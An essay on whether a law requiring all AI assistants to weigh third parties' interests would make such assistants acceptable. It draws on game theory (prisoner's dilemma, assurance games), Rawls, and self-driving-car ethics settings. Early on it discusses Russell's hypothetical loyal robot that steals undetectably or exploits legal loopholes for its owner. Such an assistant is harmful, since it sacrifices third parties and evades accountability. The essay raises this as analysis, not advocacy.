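# Would a law requiring everyone's AI assistant to consider other people make such assistants acceptable?

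## Other-regarding assistants and the cost of being the only user with one

An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and carries out tasks for its user, such as booking travel, answering mail or negotiating a bill. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) define an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that plans and carries out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. That definition mentions only the user, but most tasks involve other people, such as someone who wanted the same seat, someone further back in the queue, or the other side in a negotiation. A *third party* is anyone other than the user whom an assistant's actions affect. Gabriel and colleagues argue that a beneficial assistant has to answer to its developer and to society as well as to its user, even where their claims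 compete. This leaves open how much a user should have to give up for the others.

A *loyal assistant* pursues only its user's interests, within the law. An *other-regarding assistant* also gives weight to the interests of third parties, even when this leaves the user somewhat worse off. An assistant that writes courteous messages to get its user a better restaurant table is still loyal, because its courtesy doesn't leave the user worse off.

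Someone who adopts an other-regarding assistant while everyone else keeps a loyal one (*unilateral adoption*) bears that loss and gets no matching consideration from other people's assistants. *Strain* is a burden of living with such an assistant that is large enough to tempt the user to give it up. One possible remedy is a *uniform mandate*, a law that requires the same other-regarding constraints of every assistant on offer. People disagree about whether a mandate would remove the strain or only forbid users to escape it.

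Regard for others comes in degrees. Suppose an action would bring the user a gain g and cost third parties a loss h, in the same units. An assistant that gives third parties a weight w goes ahead only if

g > w × h

A loyal assistant has w = 0 and takes every lawful gain for its user, however much other people lose. A wholly altruistic assistant has w = 1 and counts a stranger's loss as much as its user's gain. At w = ½, an assistant will impose a loss of 10 on strangers to gain 6 for its user, but not to gain 4. A designer can also use a fixed rule instead of a weight, such as never holding two appointments for the same complaint. The user loses something under that rule too, so an assistant that follows it counts as other-regarding even though it never estimates anyone's losses.

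### Russell's two robots

Both ends of this scale cause problems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates this in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) with a household robot, Robbie, and its owner, Harriet. The wording here comes from passages quoted in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a critical review by the economist Robin Hanson on his blog Overcoming Bias.

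If the robot Robbie attends only to Harriet's preferences, and Harriet does not care about other people, nothing in its objective keeps it from taking money out of their bank accounts for her. The natural legal answer is strict liability, which would make Harriet responsible for whatever Robbie does even if she was not at fault, but Russell thinks this would only ensure that Robbie steals undetectably. He adds that even if engineers managed to rule out crime altogether, Robbie would still cut in line at the checkout whenever it could and find many other ways to benefit Harriet that are "strictly legal but become intolerable when carried out on a large scale".

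Russell says people do not already behave like this either because they have a general understanding of the moral principles behind the rules or because they lack the ingenuity to find the loopholes. Neither limits a capable loyal machine. Legislators wrote existing law for people who mostly leave its gaps alone, so "within the law" is a weaker restraint on a loyal assistant than it sounds. Russell concludes that a loyal AI is hard to make work unless its design also considers the preferences of people other than its owner. Hanson replies that where nearly everyone has a loyal robot, the robots will catch and discourage one another's cheating.

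At the far extreme, Robbie would count Harriet's preferences no more than anyone else's. A reader's review on Goodreads retells this case as a robot likely to go off to Somalia, where people need it more than its owner does. Russell argues that "no one would buy" such a robot, so no firm would build one, and humanity would get no benefit from the design. He settles for a compromise in which Robbie has some loyalty to Harriet in particular, perhaps in an amount related to what she paid. If society wants Robbie to help other people as well, it may have to compensate Harriet for the claim it makes on his services.

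The purchase argument depends on which other robots are for sale. Harriet turns down the altruistic robot partly because she can buy a loyal one, or at least a more loyal one, for the same price. If the law required every robot to consider other people, she would have to choose between such a robot and none at all, and many people who would never pick one over a loyal rival might still prefer it to doing their own errands. Even then, few people would buy a robot that leaves for Somalia, though many might buy one that declines to jump the queue. Russell's remark is therefore an objection to extreme altruism under any law, but to mild altruism mainly where more loyal robots are also for sale.

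### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Today's assistants fall between Russell's robots. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each publish a long document on how their models should behave, and both documents discuss people other than the user.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) distinguishes Claude's "principals" from third parties. Principals are Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. Their instructions count, and Claude acts on their behalf. Third parties give no instructions, but their interests still carry weight. In a negotiation, for example, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other side "but without representing their interests", which is close to the ordinary ethics of an agent or a lawyer. Anthropic asks for more when what a user wants conflicts with the wellbeing of third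 parties. Claude should then try to act in the most beneficial way, like a contractor who builds what clients ask for but will not violate the safety codes that protect others. Anthropic also asks for care over actions that are "legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society", the kind of action at issue with Russell's loyal robot.

It does not specify how much care it expects. The company generally prefers judgment to fixed rules, so it lists considerations for Claude to weigh, including how probable, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether Claude would cause it directly. It holds Claude to a higher standard for actions nobody asked for than for actions a user requested. It also wants Claude to weigh the downsides of being unhelpful, and considers it a failing to refuse a reasonable request because of unlikely harms.

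OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that its models take increasingly consequential actions and so need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. The new text has five organising values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Harm minimization and care bear most directly on third parties, but OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

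When a user's wishes conflict with a stranger's interests, what an OpenAI model should do depends on the "chain of command", the ranking in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, October version) of whose instructions prevail. Root rules, which no user can override, come first. They mostly prohibit conduct that could contribute to catastrophe, cause direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the chain of command. Next come OpenAI's system-level rules, then developers' instructions, then users', and last a set of guidelines that context alone can displace. If a user wants help in harming another person, the model should obey instructions except in specific categories that require refusal or a safer reply. A small, lawful inconvenience to a stranger does not obviously belong to any of these categories.

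OpenAI has since updated the chain of command, so the 2025 ranking is only a guide to the current one. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them philosophically and practically similar. OpenAI already showed some regard for bystanders before the revision. In an earlier account of its approach, it wrote that a model should fill in the details of a task "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

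On paper, both companies' assistants are other-regarding in part. They firmly refuse to help with grave harm. When the harm is lawful and slight, they leave much more to judgment and to the user, though Anthropic's text goes somewhat further on the stranger's behalf than OpenAI's 2025 text. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI said much the same about its own models and the new Spec.

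In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI gives developers broad latitude, trusting that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". OpenAI meant this to reassure users, but a developer whose assistant held back for the sake of strangers would also be less competitive, and so might hesitate to go further alone.

### Two patients and one clinic

A small example can show exactly what a user loses when their assistant holds back. Anna and Ben attend the same clinic, where a specialist has fewer appointments than patients want, and each uses an assistant to book. A restrained assistant books one slot, while a loyal assistant books several, waits to see which turns out most convenient, and cancels the others the evening before, too late for the clinic to fill them. In this example, the clinic charges nothing for late cancellation and no law forbids any of this.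 Below, to *hoard* means to use a loyal assistant for booking.

Economists analyse such situations as games. A *payoff* is a number that stands for how good an outcome is for one person, here over a year or so of needing appointments. Only the order of the numbers matters: 4 is better than 3, but not by any particular amount. For Anna the four possible outcomes rank like this:

- 4, if she hoards and Ben does not. She has her pick of times, and his assistant leaves plenty free.
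- 3, if neither hoards. She has less choice, but no slots go to waste and the wait is tolerable.
- 2, if both hoard. She has some choice, but empty slots pile up and everybody waits longer.
- 1, if only Ben hoards. She waits longer and takes whatever his assistant has left.

Ben ranks the outcomes in the same way from his side. In the table, Anna's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben is restrained | Ben hoards |
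|---|---|---|
| **Anna is restrained** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Anna hoards** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Anna does not know what Ben will do, but hoarding gets her 4 instead of 3 if he is restrained, and 2 instead of 1 if he hoards. Hoarding is therefore her *dominant choice*, the one that serves her best whatever he does, and it is Ben's for the same reason. An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which neither person can do better by changing only their own choice. The only equilibrium here is for both to hoard, because whoever stopped alone would drop from 2 to 1. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either of them could move from 3 to 4 by hoarding. Yet both would prefer mutual restraint, which gets them 3 each instead of 2. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each person does best by not cooperating whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all cooperated.

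If Anna alone exchanges her loyal assistant for a restrained one, the outcome moves from the bottom right cell to the top right. She gets her worst outcome, while Ben, who has changed nothing, gets his best. With thousands of patients instead of two, her sacrifice makes even less visible difference. She frees a few slots for people she will never meet, but the clinic stays as clogged as before and her own wait gets longer. She may well go back to the loyal assistant within a month.

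The companies' present rules probably would not reliably spare Anna the choice by keeping every assistant from hoarding. Anthropic treats harm that an assistant causes directly and without instructions as more serious, which counts against an assistant taking four slots on its own initiative. But if Anna asks for the four slots, her request alone does only minor harm, to one or two strangers, and plainly benefits her. The harm becomes serious only when thousands of users make the same request, and a model that weighs each request separately can find every one acceptable. The behavior of OpenAI's models would depend largely on whether holding spare appointments breaches a social norm and on how firmly the user insists.

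If a uniform mandate held every assistant to one slot and every assistant obeyed, Anna and Ben would move together from a payoff of 2 each to 3 each, and neither would have to go first. But anyone with these payoffs would still gain by *evasion*, that is, by using a loyal assistant when the mandate forbids it.

But the payoffs are an assumption about what Anna wants, and she may not want the 4. Perhaps she would be content with one slot so long as Ben had one too, and resents being the only person at the clinic whose assistant holds back. She would then rank mutual restraint above hoarding alone. The economist Amartya Sen called a game with this ordering the assurance game. The case for a mandate rests on the claim that a great many users refuse an other-regarding assistant today because other people have loyal ones, and would accept it if everyone else's assistant were restrained as well.

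## The assurance argument for requiring them of everyone

Sen's interest in such games began with public saving. In *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), he asked how heavily a society should discount the future and what policies might lead to the right amount of saving. To answer, he separated two problems that can leave people in the same bad position. The economist Peter Hammond restates both in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (2008).

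The *isolation paradox* is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The clinic's thousands of patients, for example, can each cooperate by holding back or *defect* by hoarding. The *assurance problem* differs only in that cooperating is the best choice for each player if all the others cooperate.

That difference creates a second equilibrium. Universal defection is an equilibrium in both problems, because nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate. In the assurance problem, universal cooperation is also an equilibrium, and everyone prefers it. Once everyone cooperates, nobody has a reason to stop, but people may never reach that point if each doubts that the others will cooperate.

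An observer at the clinic could not tell which problem the patients face, because they might all be hoarding in either case. Similarly, the popularity of loyal assistants does not show that users would want them under every condition. Some users might be taking advantage of others and content to continue. Others might be protecting themselves and ready to stop, and the assurance argument for a mandate is about them.

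### Sen's three rankings

Sen (1974), in *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, compared three ways in which a person might rank the outcomes of such a game. Write C for cooperating and D for defecting, with the person's own act first, so that DC means "I defect and the other cooperates". The philosopher Duncan Macintosh, whose paper *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1991) criticises Sen's proposal, lists the rankings as follows:

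| Ranking | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | DC | CC | DD | CD |
| Assurance | CC | DC | DD | CD |
| Other-regarding | CC | CD | DC | DD |

The prisoner's dilemma and assurance rankings differ only in the order of their top two outcomes. Someone with the assurance ranking still thinks cooperating alone is the worst outcome, and will defect if they expect the other person to. Someone with the other-regarding ranking would rather cooperate whatever the other person does, and would even prefer being taken advantage of to taking advantage.

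Sen's label "other-regarding" describes a person's preferences, and people with any of the three rankings might own an other-regarding assistant. But only a user with Sen's other-regarding ranking would be happy to keep one while everyone else had a loyal assistant. That user could adopt one alone without strain, so they wouldn't need a mandate.

Sen claims that two people with the prisoner's dilemma ranking do better by that selfish ranking if neither acts on it. If Anna and Ben both act on it, both hoard and each gets their third-best outcome. If both instead act as if they had the other-regarding ranking, both hold back and each gets their second-best outcome by the ranking they really have. In the clinic's original payoffs, each gets 3 instead of 2. The same happens if both act as if they had the assurance ranking and each is confident that the other will hold back.

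Sen concluded that people should encourage one another to have one of the more cooperative rankings, or at least to act as if they did. He also suggested that morality can involve ranking the rankings. For example, someone who would enjoy hoarding can still prefer to act on a ranking that puts mutual restraint first. Peacock, in a study of Sen's critique of self-interest, connects this idea with Sen's later notion of commitment, which holds that people's choices need not all serve their own goals.

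Acting as if one had different preferences takes effort, and persuading millions of people to do it would take a long time. An assistant makes it easier, because Anna can keep her own preferences while her software books as though she had different ones. A mandate could make every patient's software do this at once, and the clinic would then run better even if all its patients were selfish. But evasion would still tempt Anna, as before. The temptation would go away only if she held the assurance ranking herself.

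### The clinic with assurance payoffs

Suppose she does. Anna's best outcome, worth 4, is now that neither she nor Ben hoards. Hoarding alone is worth 3 to her, both hoarding is worth 2, and being the only one not to hoard is worth 1. Ben's payoffs mirror hers.

| | Ben is restrained | Ben hoards |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna is restrained** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Anna hoards** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

With thousands of patients, what matters is how many of the others hold back. Let x be the fraction whose assistants keep to one slot. Under a mandate this is the *compliance share*, the fraction of users whose assistants actually follow the law. Treat each patient who competes with Anna for a time as a random draw from the rest, so that she meets a restrained assistant with probability x and a hoarding one with probability 1 − x. Her average payoffs are:

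restraint: 4x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 3x

hoarding: 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x

Restraint is better for her when 1 + 3x is greater than 2 + x, or when x is greater than one half. The same calculation with the original prisoner's dilemma payoffs gives 1 + 2x for restraint and 2 + 2x for hoarding. These averages depend on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order, so they illustrate the mechanism and do not measure anything at a real clinic.

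| Share of others restrained (x) | Assurance: restraint | Assurance: hoarding | Dilemma: restraint | Dilemma: hoarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| ¼ | 1.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| ½ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| ¾ | 3.25 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

In the dilemma, Anna becomes better off as more people hold back, because the clinic runs better for everyone. But hoarding stays ahead by exactly 1 in every row of the table, so the rule is no less tempting to break when others comply. With assurance payoffs, the temptation shrinks as more people comply, disappears at one half and then reverses. When everyone else complies, complying gets her 4, her best outcome, and a loyal assistant would only make her worse off. If many users are like this, a mandate that everyone obeyed would remove their strain completely.

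The threshold of one half comes from the particular payoffs. More generally, let a be what Anna loses by holding back when others hoard, and b what she gains by holding back when others hold back too. Restraint is better for her when bx is greater than a(1 − x), which means when

x > a / (a + b)

Here a and b are both 1, so the threshold is one half. A patient whose illness makes a longer wait dangerous might have a = 3 and b = 1. She would hold back only if she expected at least three quarters of the others to do so.

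The value of a comes from the longer wait a patient faces if she is the only one who shows restraint. The source of b is less obvious because, as Hammond points out, one person in a large population has a negligible effect on the share who cooperate. Anna's restraint doesn't noticeably shorten her own wait, and hoarding always gives her more times to choose from. If she cared only about appointments, hoarding would be better for her at every value of x, as it is in the dilemma.

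So b has to come from how she feels about other people and about the rule. She might dislike taking slots from patients who are leaving some for her. Hammond considers two ways of changing people's payoffs to turn an isolation paradox into an assurance problem. One is to add a "warm glow", the economist James Andreoni's term for the satisfaction people get from contributing. The other is to have people value the rule itself more as more people follow it. Either could make b positive, but neither follows from the way clinics work. The assurance argument therefore depends on the empirical question of how many users are *conditional cooperators*, people who contribute to a common good if enough others do.

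### When cooperation has to be complete

Hammond's version of the assurance problem is much stricter than the clinic example. A person does better by defecting if even a small fraction of the others defect, and cooperating is best only if all of them cooperate. In a continuous population, "all" means "almost all", since one person is too small to count. The payoff from cooperating has to jump upwards when x, the share of people who cooperate, reaches 1. Otherwise it could not be lower than the payoff from defecting at every share below 1 and clearly higher at 1.

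*Assuring Cooperation* (Wein 2010) retells a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau with this structure. A group of hunters surrounds a stag, which will feed them all well if everyone keeps his place. If one hunter leaves to chase a passing rabbit, the stag escapes through the gap, and the others would have done better to chase rabbits too.

The difference between the two versions matters a great deal for a mandate, because no law achieves complete compliance. A single evader could undo the reassurance if users needed everyone else's assistant to be restrained, but if they need only half to be, the law can still reassure them even when many people evade it.

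Most everyday uses of an assistant are probably closer to the clinic than to the stag hunt. One hoarder among a thousand patients takes a few extra slots, and the others hardly notice. But a hundred restrained assistants might leave the last ticket to a concert to a fair draw, while a single loyal one buys it the moment it appears, so their restraint benefits only the buyer. A mandate covering both kinds of task would reassure people about clinic appointments but might well fail to reassure them about concert tickets.

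People can insist that everyone comply even when their own losses would grow only gradually with the number of violators. Someone who says "I'll do it if everybody does" may mean it literally, and may feel released from that commitment after reading a news story about one rich man's illegal assistant. Finding out how many people think this way would take surveys and experiments.

Hammond adds that full cooperation is not always best for the group. In voting, for example, there is a point where another vote adds too little to the outcome to justify the effort of casting it. Similarly, a clinic might do better if a few patients with unpredictable working hours could hold a second slot. The best mandate might therefore allow exceptions, although each one makes it harder for everyone else to tell whether people are following the rule.

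### What a law changes

A mandate can change what Anna does by changing what she expects, without changing how she ranks the outcomes. While nearly every assistant on offer is loyal, she expects x to be close to zero and hoards in self-defence. Once a law requires the same restraint of every assistant, she can expect x to be close to 1, and she holds back.

With the prisoner's dilemma ranking, she would hoard even if her expectation changed. The law would have to prevent her from hoarding or penalize her for it, and in the numbers above an expected fine of more than 1 would be enough. With the assurance ranking, she doesn't need to be threatened herself, as long as she believes the law will restrain other people.

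The political philosopher John Rawls used this idea to explain why even a just society needs enforcement. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), he takes the distinction between isolation and assurance from Sen and applies it to public goods, which everyone enjoys in the same amount whether or not they contributed. National defence is his standard example, and a short waiting list is nearly a public good too. For Rawls, the isolation problem is to recognise these situations and find the binding collective agreement that would be best for all. The assurance problem is to convince the people who have agreed that the others are keeping to it.

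Rawls thinks this second task remains even when everyone has the same sense of justice. People do their share in a fair scheme when they believe that others, "or sufficiently many of them", will do theirs, which is a weaker condition than Hammond's. But in a large society they do not know one another well enough to be sure. Rawls gives the example of a voluntary income tax. Honest taxpayers would suspect that some were not paying and would be tempted to hold back too, and the scheme could collapse because people were generally aware of this temptation.

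The lack of an official interpretation makes things worse because people can easily excuse themselves. At the clinic, patients could disagree in good faith about whether two bookings for two complaints count as hoarding, and each would tend to decide in their own favour. A law can define hoarding, and public penalties then remove the grounds for suspecting everyone else. Rawls expects that in a well-ordered society the penalties would be mild and the state might never have to use them, since the general belief that enforcement works is mostly enough to secure compliance.

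The assurance argument is the best reason to think a mandate would not feel like a burden. On Rawls's account, people who are willing to hold back if others do have good reason to want enforcement. Anna was ready to hold back if Ben did, so she would welcome a law that binds them both.

Rawls argues that coercion is rational from each person's point of view if the good in question is to everyone's advantage and all would agree to arrange for it. Enforcement must also protect more of people's liberty than it takes away, after counting its cost and the risk that officials will interfere wrongly. A mandate limited to booking at a clinic might meet these conditions, since all patients wait for appointments. A mandate covering every task an assistant performs would be less likely to meet them, because some users would often hold back and seldom benefit from others' restraint.

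Passing a law also does not guarantee that people will take it seriously. Wein argues that in practice every solution to a prisoner's dilemma leads to an assurance game, including Thomas Hobbes's proposal to appoint a sovereign who punishes defectors. It makes sense to obey an authority if enough other people take it seriously. Otherwise it is not really an authority, and anyone who obeys it alone is worse off. Wein argues that officials face the same problem, because they need some assurance that their colleagues will treat the law as binding.

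Anna therefore acts on the share of assistants she expects to comply, which can differ from the true share. Suppose 80 per cent comply but she believes only 40 per cent do. She expects 2.2 from holding back and 2.4 from hoarding, so she looks for a way to hoard, even though holding back would in fact be better for her. Wein calls anything that raises people's confidence in one another an assurance "amplifier" and anything that lowers it a "damper". His example of a damper is learning that one's fellow stag hunters have been buying a rabbit cookbook. A popular guide to unlocking assistants would similarly lower the confidence of the clinic's patients in one another, and regular published inspections might raise it.

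Here a mandate on assistants has an advantage over an income tax, because a regulator could test the few products that most people use, while the tax authority depends on millions of separate returns. Anna would have to trust that the inspectors had tested Ben's assistant and that he had not replaced it, but she would not have to know or trust Ben himself. Inspection may also be more reliable than goodwill. In his later work Rawls looked for assurance in public reason, the practice of justifying laws to fellow citizens on grounds they can all accept, but Thrasher and Vallier, in *The Fragility of Consensus*, judge public reason too fragile to provide it.

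But assurance cannot relieve every kind of discontent. Manolatos (2018), in *Rawlsian Stability and the Hazards of Envy*, argues that philosophers who read Rawls through game theory overlook envy, which Rawls treats as a separate threat to a just society. People compare their positions even when they trust everyone to do their share. A one-slot rule is harder on a nurse with changing shifts than on a retired neighbour, and she may resent how little he gives up even if she is certain he follows the rule.

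### Macintosh's objection

Macintosh does not dispute that people with cooperative preferences can do well together. But he thinks it would usually not be rational for someone with the prisoner's dilemma ranking to adopt one of Sen's alternative rankings.

If Anna adopts the other-regarding ranking, she does worse by her original standard, whatever Ben does. If Ben keeps his old preferences, he can hoard at her expense and she will let him. If he changes too, she misses the chance to hoard at his expense. This is the same problem as with unilateral adoption, except that Anna has changed her preferences instead of her assistant.

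The assurance ranking protects Anna better, since it lets her hoard when she knows that Ben will. Macintosh's verdict on it depends on whether people can see what others do. If they can, two people with assurance preferences can each get the other to cooperate by cooperating themselves. When choices are secret, each is willing to cooperate if the other does, but knowing this about each other gives neither a reason to begin, because Anna's decision depends on Ben's and his depends on hers.

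Sen thought that common knowledge of one another's preferences and rationality would give people the assurance they need. Macintosh rightly disagrees, because mutual restraint and mutual hoarding are both equilibria, and both are consistent with everything Anna and Ben know about each other. If Anna thinks there is exactly a 50% chance that Ben will hold back, both choices give her the same expected payoff.

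Appointments are a case of secret choice, because patients do not see how many slots other people's assistants hold. Macintosh's argument therefore counts against the hope that users will show restraint just because they are well disposed. It is a much weaker objection to a mandate, and even supports one, because an enforced law could lead users to expect restraint from others, which preferences alone cannot do.

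Macintosh also objects to acting as if one had a different ranking. Someone who prefers hoarding alone to mutual restraint, but also prefers to act as though the reverse were true, has contradictory preferences. Macintosh calls such a person "conflicted, not moral". Giving the cooperative ranking to an assistant avoids the contradiction, since Anna then has one ranking and her software follows another. But Anna is now in conflict with her assistant, and she feels the strain whenever she looks at a booking and wishes the software had taken three more.

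### An assistant its user cannot quietly drop

Defenders of a mandate can reply that Macintosh is discussing preferences, which people can change or ignore in private, whereas a law would fix the assistant. His discussion of the philosopher David Gauthier shows why this might matter. Gauthier proposed that rational people would dispose themselves to cooperate with anyone who had the same disposition. Macintosh objects that the disposition is useful to Anna only until Ben has seen it and acted on it. After that, she does better to abandon it and hoard. Ben can foresee this, so her disposition does not reassure him.

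A disposition that Anna could not abandon would solve the problem, and Macintosh agrees that it would be a genuine guarantee. People cannot easily give themselves such a disposition, but a legally fixed assistant comes close. Neither Anna nor Ben can talk their own assistant out of the one-slot rule once the other's has made its booking, and both know this.

Macintosh answers that an irrevocable disposition can "only force Co-operation, not rationalize it". Acquiring the disposition may be rational, but when the time comes to act, the person would still do better to defect and is just unable to. This hardly matters to the clinic, since a slot that Anna couldn't hoard is as useful to the next patient as one she gave up gladly.

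Which ranking a user has matters a great deal for strain. With the prisoner's dilemma ranking, Anna could sensibly vote for the mandate and still wish at every booking that it did not apply to her. With the assurance ranking, she has no such wish once she trusts that the others are complying. If the restriction on her own assistant stopped working one day, she would still book only one slot. So the reply to Macintosh secures cooperation from both kinds of user, but only the conditional cooperator is free of strain.

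It also has a drawback that Sen's assurance ranking does not. Someone with that ranking stops cooperating when too many others defect, but an assistant bound by a simple one-slot rule follows it however many people evade the law. The assistant therefore behaves like a person with the other-regarding ranking, whom Macintosh says others can exploit. The more reliably lawful assistants hold back, the more an evader can take. So whether Anna will put up with her assistant depends on whether Ben's is as hard to replace as hers, and on how much evasion she would tolerate before wanting a loyal one again.

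Even if the assistant complied perfectly, the mandate would not constrain its user. Anna could still legally phone the clinic and book three more slots herself. That would mean half an hour on hold, which most people won't bother with for a slightly more convenient appointment, though many would for a scan that might find a tumour.

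## The argument that compulsion is needed even when everyone complies

The case for a mandate can hold even if Anna lacks the assurance ranking and would still rather have a loyal assistant when everyone else at the clinic has a restrained one. She can want a law that binds her too, because she prefers mutual restraint to mutual hoarding. But the law would have to compel her, since knowing that everyone else will comply would not be enough to make her comply.

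Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue this way about self-driving cars in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2016). A self-driving car might face a crash in which someone will die whatever it does, so its software needs an instruction about whom to protect. Each user could choose that instruction (a *personal ethics setting*), or the law could require the same one in every car (a *mandatory ethics setting*). Gogoll and Müller think personal settings would make everyone less safe, even though they seem to suit a society whose members disagree about ethics.

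### Three people in two cars

*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of slides on the article, reproduces its central example. In the example, three people travel in two cars, so one of them rides alone, and each person is equally likely to be in any seat. The occupants of one car must die, and each car is equally likely to be the one whose software determines which car that is. If both cars protect their own passengers, one person dies half the time and two people die the other half, an average of 1.5 deaths. If both cars use the mandatory setting, which minimises deaths, only the person riding alone dies. Each traveller's risk of death is therefore one half with selfish settings and one third with the mandatory one.

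Everyone is safer if all the cars minimise deaths, but nobody has a selfish reason to go first. Pan's slides illustrate this with a driver called Johanna. Even if she believes that everyone else has chosen to minimise harm, she has a strong reason to make her own car value her life above all others. The assumptions of the example are enough to work out her risk of dying in each case:

| | Others minimise deaths | Others protect themselves |
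|---|---|---|
| **Johanna minimises deaths** | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Johanna protects herself** | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The selfish setting helps Johanna only when she is alone in the car that decides, which happens one time in six. It therefore lowers her risk by one sixth whatever the others do, and each time it saves her, two other people die instead. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the clinic, except that lives are at stake rather than appointments.

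Gogoll and Müller accept that some people start out willing to sacrifice themselves for a greater number. In a passage that Bracanović discusses in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, they expect these people to notice that selfish drivers are taking advantage of them, and eventually to switch to selfish settings too. But someone who switches only for that reason sounds like a conditional cooperator, and might happily switch back once a law restrained everybody else. Johanna would not switch back, and Gogoll and Müller need compulsion as well as reassurance because of people like her.

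They propose state regulation as the remedy. The easiest method, they say, would be an industry standard that directly requires manufacturers to make every car minimise the harm to all the people affected. Johanna could keep her preferences, but no manufacturer could legally sell her a car that acted on them.

### Disagreement about what the law should require

Bracanović thinks self-driving cars should have no rules for choosing between lives, whether set by their owners or required by law. He objects to a mandate partly because the state would take a moral decision away from people when lives are at stake. He considers the reply that citizens could vote to give up some autonomy in return for safer roads. He answers that a majority can be wrong, and that a vote can't settle this question any more than it can settle the ethics of abortion or capital punishment.

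Gogoll and Müller have a better reply, because they appeal to each person's interest rather than to a majority's moral opinion. One traveller may think it wrong to sacrifice one person to save two, while another thinks it a duty. Both are less likely to die if the law requires every car to minimise deaths, so they can both accept the law without settling their dispute.

This argument works only if people care more about their safety than about their moral objection, and only if they face similar risks. In the example, someone who always rides alone dies half the time with selfish settings and every time with the mandatory one, while people who always ride in pairs never die with the mandatory one. The rule is in everyone's interest only as long as nobody knows whether they will ride alone or in a pair.

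A one-slot rule at the clinic is less vulnerable to the moral objection. It doesn't sacrifice anyone's life to shorten other people's wait, and people with very different moral views already put up with rules about queues. But if a law required every assistant to give strangers a particular weight w, people who disagree about what they owe strangers would also disagree about what w should be. Gogoll and Müller's reply could justify only a weight at which every group of users expected to gain.

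### A knob for the user

In *The Ethical Knob*, the legal scholars Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) propose leaving the choice to the passenger. Their imagined knob has three settings: altruistic, which gives priority to other people's lives; impartial, which counts all lives equally; and egoistic, which puts the passenger's life first. In a more refined version, the passenger can also choose any point in between.

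Suppose a passenger gives her own life a weight of 0.6 and a pedestrian's 0.4, which is the same as setting w to two thirds. Swerving carries a 50% risk of killing her, and staying on course a 90% risk of killing the pedestrian. The weighted loss is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for staying on course, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, the weighted loss for staying on course would fall to 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although an impartial car would still swerve.

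Contissa and colleagues have a legal reason for preferring this arrangement. Courts may excuse a driver who kills someone to save her own life, but a programmer who makes the same choice in advance is not in danger and may have no such excuse. They also worry that if the law required self-driving cars to be impartial, many people would refuse to use them, even though these cars may be much safer than human drivers.

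The knob does not solve Johanna's problem, since she would turn it to egoistic. Contissa and colleagues suggest that insurers would probably charge her more if she did. They also doubt that the law should allow every setting, because a passenger who weights her own life at 0.95 would have the car kill a pedestrian for certain to spare her a 10% risk of death. They leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness is acceptable. Their proposal is closer to a mandate than it first appears, because the law would set a minimum level of regard for others and users could only go above it. If most people are like Johanna, most knobs would end up at that minimum, so its level would matter a great deal.

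An assistant could have a similar knob, and a charge for the selfish setting could work as well as a ban. But insurers charge selfish drivers more because injured people can claim compensation. Nobody can sue Anna for making them wait slightly longer, so the clinic or the state would have to impose the charge.

### Schelling's hockey players

Professional ice hockey is a real case of people wanting a rule they do not follow voluntarily. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, quotes a 1969 Newsweek report published after a stick injured the brain of the Boston player Teddy Green. Players still went without helmets out of vanity, for fear of ridicule, or because they thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't "because the other guys don't". If the league required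 helmets, he added, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would wear one whatever anybody said, but Schelling remarks that Boston television viewers knew he did not.

According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players left to themselves always skate without helmets but almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots. The economist Robert Frank, in a passage quoted by Econlib, explains this as a prisoner's dilemma. A bareheaded player may see and hear a little better, which helps his team win. Other players then take off their helmets too, the advantage disappears, and everyone is in more danger. This explanation assumes that players value the better odds of winning more than the extra safety, an assumption made explicit in EconPort's classroom version, the *Hockey Helmet Rules Game*.

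Newsweek's anonymous player does not obviously fit this explanation. He plays without a helmet because the others do, and he expects nobody would mind a rule, which sounds more like the assurance ranking. We can't tell from the ballots which explanation is right, since players with either ranking would vote for the rule. A better test would be how many players would take their helmets off again if referees stopped checking.

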